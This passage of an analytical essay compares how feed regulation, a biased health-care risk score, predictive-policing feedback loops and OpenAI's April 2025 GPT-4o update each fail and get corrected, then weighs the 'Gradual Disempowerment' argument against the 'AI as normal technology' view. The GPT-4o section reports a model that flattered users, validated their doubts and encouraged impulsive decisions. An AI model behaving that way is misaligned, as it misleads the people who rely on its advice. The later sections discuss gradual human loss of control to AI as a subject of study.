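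The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission adopted on 17 September 2026, would go further for children. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to minors, a rule that officials told Martin came directly from the TikTok investigation. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* explains that the act would also reverse the burden of proof. The largest platforms would have to submit a compliance plan to the Commission and an independent auditor, and the Commission could demand corrections. This addresses Dittmer's complaint about the DSA, but the act is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how it would work.

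Separate protections for children require platforms to find out which users are children. The National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act* points out that verifying every user's age means processing adults' data too. The proposal reduces this drawback by requiring each member state to offer a free way to verify age that preserves privacy. But it doesn't exempt small companies, which would find new design rules and age checks harder to afford than TikTok would.

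Requiring a regulator to approve every ranking change before launch would be impractical. A large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. If one in ten led to a launch, the regulator would have to approve at least four changes per working day from that platform alone. Repairs would wait in the same queue, including emergency changes like those Facebook made after the 2020 election. The regulator would also lack the evidence it most needed, because nobody can know a ranking's two-year effects until it has run for two years. Approval makes more sense for rare, large changes, such as a new objective or a new type of model.

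American courts may not allow many of these options. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of the choices platforms make about content as protected speech, but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. Companies are already challenging narrower rules. Meta asked a court to block a California law against recommending posts to minors without their parents' consent, saying the law would force it to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026)). A government that can withhold approval from a ranking can also use that power to make its critics less visible.

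### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has the longest experience with detailed state control over feeds. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Several resemble EU rules: companies must regularly review their algorithms, may not design them to cause addiction, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that a company uses to describe their interests.

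The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values and to show approved kinds of information in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. Services that can influence public opinion must submit an assessment of their algorithms and register them within ten working days of starting. Registration therefore isn't strictly approval before launch, although some services also need a security assessment.

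It is hard to tell from the results whether state control corrects feeds. In November 2024 the authorities announced a campaign against problems such as manipulated trending lists and "information cocoons", their term for feeds that narrow what people see. Officials evidently thought these problems were still widespread more than two and a half years after the rules took effect. That could mean that registration doesn't work, or that an active regulator keeps finding new problems. Independent researchers could help settle this, but they have little freedom to publish findings that embarrass the government.

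China's rules are clearer evidence about the risk to speech. The same powers cover addictive design and political content, so a company can't easily comply on the first and resist on the second. China censored its media long before it had these rules, and an EU regulator would face courts, elections and a free press that a Chinese one does not. But those protections can weaken, and a later government could still use a power to approve rankings. A safer law would regulate how companies test their feeds and which behavioural signals they use, but never which opinions rank highly. It would also require officials to publish every request they send to a platform.

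### Matching the option to the failure

Published holdouts and staged launches look like the best place to start. They work for almost any objective, don't require officials to judge content, and would produce evidence for choosing among the other options. They aren't enough when a company knows about a harm and prefers not to fix it. In that case, a regulator needs binding duties and deadlines, and the TikTok case will show whether the DSA can supply them for a recommender system. Prior approval seems justified only for a few major changes, mostly to children's feeds, where the potential harm is greatest and adults' access to information is least affected.

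Tracing failures to their causes remains the weakest step. Only experiments that change one part of a ranking at a time help much with this, and none of these options guarantees that companies will run them.

| Option | Steps it mainly repairs | Evidence that it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and audit | Finding, acting | TikTok reportedly identified some risks itself, but its feed case has produced no final decision | Slow; some pressure on legal speech |
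| Explicit signals in place of viewing time | Acting, reversing | Plausible, but needs a live trial | Less personalisation; people can ask for harmful content |
| Survey-based ranking | Finding, acting | Good company results for satisfaction, weak for collective harms | Whoever writes the questions gains influence |
| Approval across divides | Acting | Works for notes on X; small or uncertain effects in feeds | Can bury minority views |
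| Published holdouts | Finding, some tracing | Companies have found slow effects this way | Withholds changes from some users; misses spillover |
| Non-personalised feed | Reversing, for one user | Reportedly used by 0.2% on TikTok | Poor recommendations; little protection if few switch |
| Third-party ranking and open protocols | Acting, reversing | Technically workable; effects on society unknown | Friends' privacy; unclear funding; diffuse responsibility |
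| Staged launch and tested reversal | Finding, reversing | Strong in principle for sudden faults, weak for slow ones | Slower launches |
| Approval before deployment | Acting, before harm spreads | Quick result on TikTok Lite; unclear results in China | State control over speech; delayed repairs; burden on small firms |

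## Judging whether other machine learning systems fail in the same way

Hospitals, police forces and chatbot companies also rely on machine learning, and some of their systems may be as hard to correct as a feed. Four questions help to judge any particular one:

- **Does its output change its training data?** If it does, the data can hide an error and make the cause harder to trace.
- **Is there an independent measure of the truth?** People find errors by comparing the output with something that the system neither produced nor optimised.
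- **Can people withdraw it without breaking what depends on it?** If they can't, they may keep a system that they know is faulty.
- **Does one party control it?** Someone needs the power to order a repair.

Feeds do badly on most of these criteria. Clicks train the ranking, surveys capture only part of what matters, and many businesses depend on the current ranking. One company controls the ranking, but not how authors and readers respond to it.

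### A health-care score that predicted cost

Many US health systems use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically selected patients whose risk score was above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

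The score was supposed to reflect how much care a patient would need, but it predicted how much the patient would cost in the following year. Cost is a plausible proxy because sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

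To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the percentage of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software's maker could easily have missed this, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. The maker had left race out of the inputs, but that didn't prevent the bias. Doctors corrected only a little of it. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if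 the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest of them.

Diagnoses and blood tests gave the researchers an independent measure of health, and they also knew exactly what the software was predicting. That let them trace the bias to its cause. They then trained new models on the same inputs to predict different things:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
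|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from a test on past records. The maker and the researchers planned to put an improved version into a future release, so the test doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

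The case has since become a standard test for new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a technique that identified cost as the biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients. If hospitals can run checks like this routinely, they won't need to wait for outside researchers with unusually good data.

This failure was hard to notice but apparently easy to repair. The software's output had little effect on its data, since only 1.3% of the observations came from patients in the programme. One company controlled the product and could change what it predicted without withdrawing it. But predicting cost was common across the industry, so many other products still needed checking after this one was fixed.

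### Police patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records influence the next day's patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this can go wrong even if officers always record crime accurately.

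Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. To be proportional to crime, about 52.4% of patrols should go to B. A police department starts by splitting patrols evenly, then each month divides them in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area the month before.

| Month | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% |
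| 13 | 75.8% |
| 25 | 90.8% |

The department has the right answer in the second month but keeps adjusting its patrols. B now has more patrols and slightly more crime per patrol, so its share of the records keeps growing. In Ensign and colleagues' model, which adds up records over time, all the patrols also end up in B. If the two areas have equal crime, the long-run split depends on the starting records and chance, and the software doesn't correct it to an even one.

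Here the forecast changes only which crimes the police see, while the crime rates stay fixed. This differs from performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to one other area at a time. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% against the second-highest area and 61.0% against a randomly chosen one, but their model sent 100% there in both cases. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error, because those reports don't depend on where officers go, but didn't remove it.

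The proposed repair discards a larger share of the crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% go to B, the department ignores 90% of the incidents that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The two areas then have equal weight, because the share of patrols multiplied by the share of incidents kept is 0.09 for both. When the researchers filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions in the simulation fluctuated around the correct rates. A department could filter the inputs without access to the software's internal workings.

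The repair works only if residents report crime and officers record it at its true rate. If people in one area rarely call the police, or officers there make arrests for things they would ignore elsewhere, the filtered data will still be wrong. The study is a simulation, so it doesn't show how often real departments fell into this loop. Los Angeles, one of PredPol's best-known customers, stopped using it in 2020. A department can go back to planning patrols without the software, but the old arrests stay in its records and in people's criminal histories.

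### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a more recent case, and OpenAI corrected it much faster. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

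| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the launch |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the launch |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The failure began much as one in a recommender feed might. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score possible answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

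Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, but choosing them is the same problem as choosing how much a reply should count in X's feed.

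OpenAI's tests before launch also failed in a familiar way. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Several things made the failure easier to correct after launch:

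- **People could see it in a single conversation.** Anyone who described a bad plan and got lavish praise had reason to suspect a problem. Nobody can spot a small rise in political hostility that way.
- **The change was sudden.** Users could compare the model with the one they had been talking to a few days earlier.
- **OpenAI had a written standard.** Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so its staff didn't have to settle what the model should do.
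- **The old version still worked.** OpenAI controlled the whole service, and people had had only a few days to get used to the new model.

The feedback loop was also slow. Users' ratings can influence later training, but OpenAI releases new versions at intervals, so it could restore the old version before the flattering answers had shaped many new ratings. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, users might have adapted and rated each version highly, and OpenAI would have had no obvious version to restore.

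### Why the whole model was harder to withdraw

OpenAI had much more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself. It removed the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users complained. OpenAI (2026) said that these users wanted more time to move their work and liked the model's warmth. When the company announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder noted that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and that more than 20,000 had signed petitions against the decision. Some users had formed romantic relationships with characters that the model played. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to build their own versions.

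GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 21 months when OpenAI retired it, while the faulty update had been there for only a few days. The same company controlled both and could technically remove either, so the difference supports the claim that dependence makes withdrawal harder. The complaints don't show whether OpenAI should have kept the model. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that name GPT-4o, but these are allegations. OpenAI also limited the disruption by keeping the model available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

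The answers to the four questions differ considerably across these systems:

| System | Output changes its data | Independent measure | Withdrawal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Strongly | Weak for social harms | Easy for one user, costly for the company | One company, but not over authors |
| Health-care score | Weakly | Diagnoses and blood tests | A new target can replace the old one | One maker, with an industry-wide habit |
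| Predictive policing | Strongly | Partial, from residents' reports and surveys | Easy to stop, but records remain | The police department |
| GPT-4o update | Slowly | Users and staff could read the answers | Easy within days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o after 21 months | Slowly | Disputed | Hard for attached users | OpenAI |

A serious error can evidently go unnoticed without a feedback loop, since the health-care score had almost none. Control by one party isn't enough to prevent such an error. An independent measure seems to matter most for finding an error, and in the health-care case it also indicated how to fix it. But three cases can't establish a general rule, and these may give too hopeful a picture, because researchers can document an error only if they can measure it. Systems without an independent measure are therefore less likely to appear in any list of known failures.

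### From slow failures to catastrophic ones

Some researchers think that slow, uncorrected failures could eventually cause humanity to lose control of its future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-developed version of this argument, which follows Christiano's essay in some respects. It doesn't assume a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to take power.

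Their argument starts from why economies, cultures and governments serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the US, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

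If AI takes over most of this work, people will no longer be needed for it and will lose much of their influence. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. An automated police force would also be less likely than human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

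People might not notice their disempowerment because they could be getting richer. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages still rise from 60 to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic goods.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, culture and government can weaken one another. If people lose their jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence voters and laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

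The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, accumulative existential risk. Many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. Disempowerment doesn't need such a shock, because people can lose influence while everything appears to run smoothly.

How far harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society repairs them. If AI adds 5 units of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the total each year, the damage levels off at 5/0.20 = 25 units. If society repairs only 5% a year, it levels off at 5/0.05 = 100 units. A society that collapses at 60 units would survive the first case but not the second, although AI adds the same damage each year in both. The argument is therefore strongest if AI also damages the courts, newspapers and research that people use to correct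 errors.

### What feeds can't show about these risks

The evidence on feeds supports some parts of these arguments. Companies do optimise poor proxies, loops do make causes hard to trace, and some failures last for years. But catastrophe requires several further premises:

- **AI can replace people in most important roles.** A feed changes what people see, but it still needs them to make posts, read them and buy what the advertisers sell.
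- **Competition forces people to hand over control.** Facebook stopped counting angry reactions without a measurable loss of activity, so a company can sometimes correct a system without falling behind.
- **Institutions stop serving people they don't need.** Oil states are some evidence for this, but democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work and still vote.
- **Failures in different institutions reinforce each other.** With feeds, courts and regulators have been slow, but they have pushed against the companies.
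- **Harm builds up faster than people can repair it, and eventually they can't recover.** Researchers have found mostly small effects of ranking on polarisation, and nobody has shown that these keep growing.

None of these five premises is absurd, and the first looks more plausible as AI improves. But a study of feeds could confirm every claim about slow correction without showing whether any of the five is true. The health-care and policing cases don't show this either, since both concern errors in fairly narrow decisions.

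### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity and the internet, but to spread slowly enough for society to adapt.

A capable model changes an industry only after somebody turns it into a useful product and organisations change how they work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system must test it on its own patients, connect it to its records, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they redesigned their factories to get the most out of them. Delays can be longer where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and insurers demand evidence.

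These delays give people time to discover failures while the damage is limited. They can write standards, sue companies, train inspectors and keep the power to overrule a system. On this view, people don't have to predict every failure, but they need institutions that can recover from mistakes. The health-care case fits this quite well. Researchers found the bias, the maker confirmed it, and switching to a better target removed most of it in tests. The century of stable labour shares is also evidence for adaptation, since it covers the spread of electricity, cars and computers.

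Supporters of the disempowerment argument have three main replies. The first is that slow adoption doesn't remove the danger, because the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues already assumes gradual change. More time helps only if people use it to protect their influence. Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to faster rivals, and workers may stop learning skills they expect AI to replace.

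Another reply is that some products spread quickly because no institution has to change first. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Its tests hadn't kept up with this change. But a person who asks a chatbot for advice hasn't given it legal or financial power, so fast adoption by consumers is weak evidence that governments and large companies will give up control equally fast.

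The strongest reply is that earlier technologies automated particular tasks, and people moved to others that machines couldn't do. Societies adapted while they still needed nearly everyone's labour, so their success can't show what would happen without that need. This is a fair point, but it also means that Kulveit and colleagues have no direct example of the process they predict. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which could reveal a loss of human influence before it is complete.

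### Whether institutions serve people well now

Kulveit and colleagues begin by assuming that today's societal systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Critics object that this is too generous and that the paper gives little evidence for it. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) analysed 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The data predate modern feeds and chatbots, so neither can have caused those losses.

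Critics also doubt that the public is well placed to notice a decline. In an international survey, the share of US adults at or below the lowest numbered level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only a rough guide to how well people can judge their institutions, but low literacy would make it harder to follow a dispute about a complicated AI system.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in a footnote. They claim only that some mechanisms keep these systems partly in line with what people want, and that AI could weaken those mechanisms, not that the systems are just or satisfy people completely. That is enough for their prediction of a decline, because a government that only partly responds to its citizens can still become less responsive.

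How well institutions already work matters more for choosing a remedy. If they work fairly well, governments can concentrate on preserving voters' influence as AI spreads. If they already ignore most voters, preserving them would protect a bad arrangement, and a plan that relies on them to tax AI companies or regulate feeds may fail from the start. Preparing for AI would then include reforms to lobbying, courts and public education, even though the problems they address are much older than AI.
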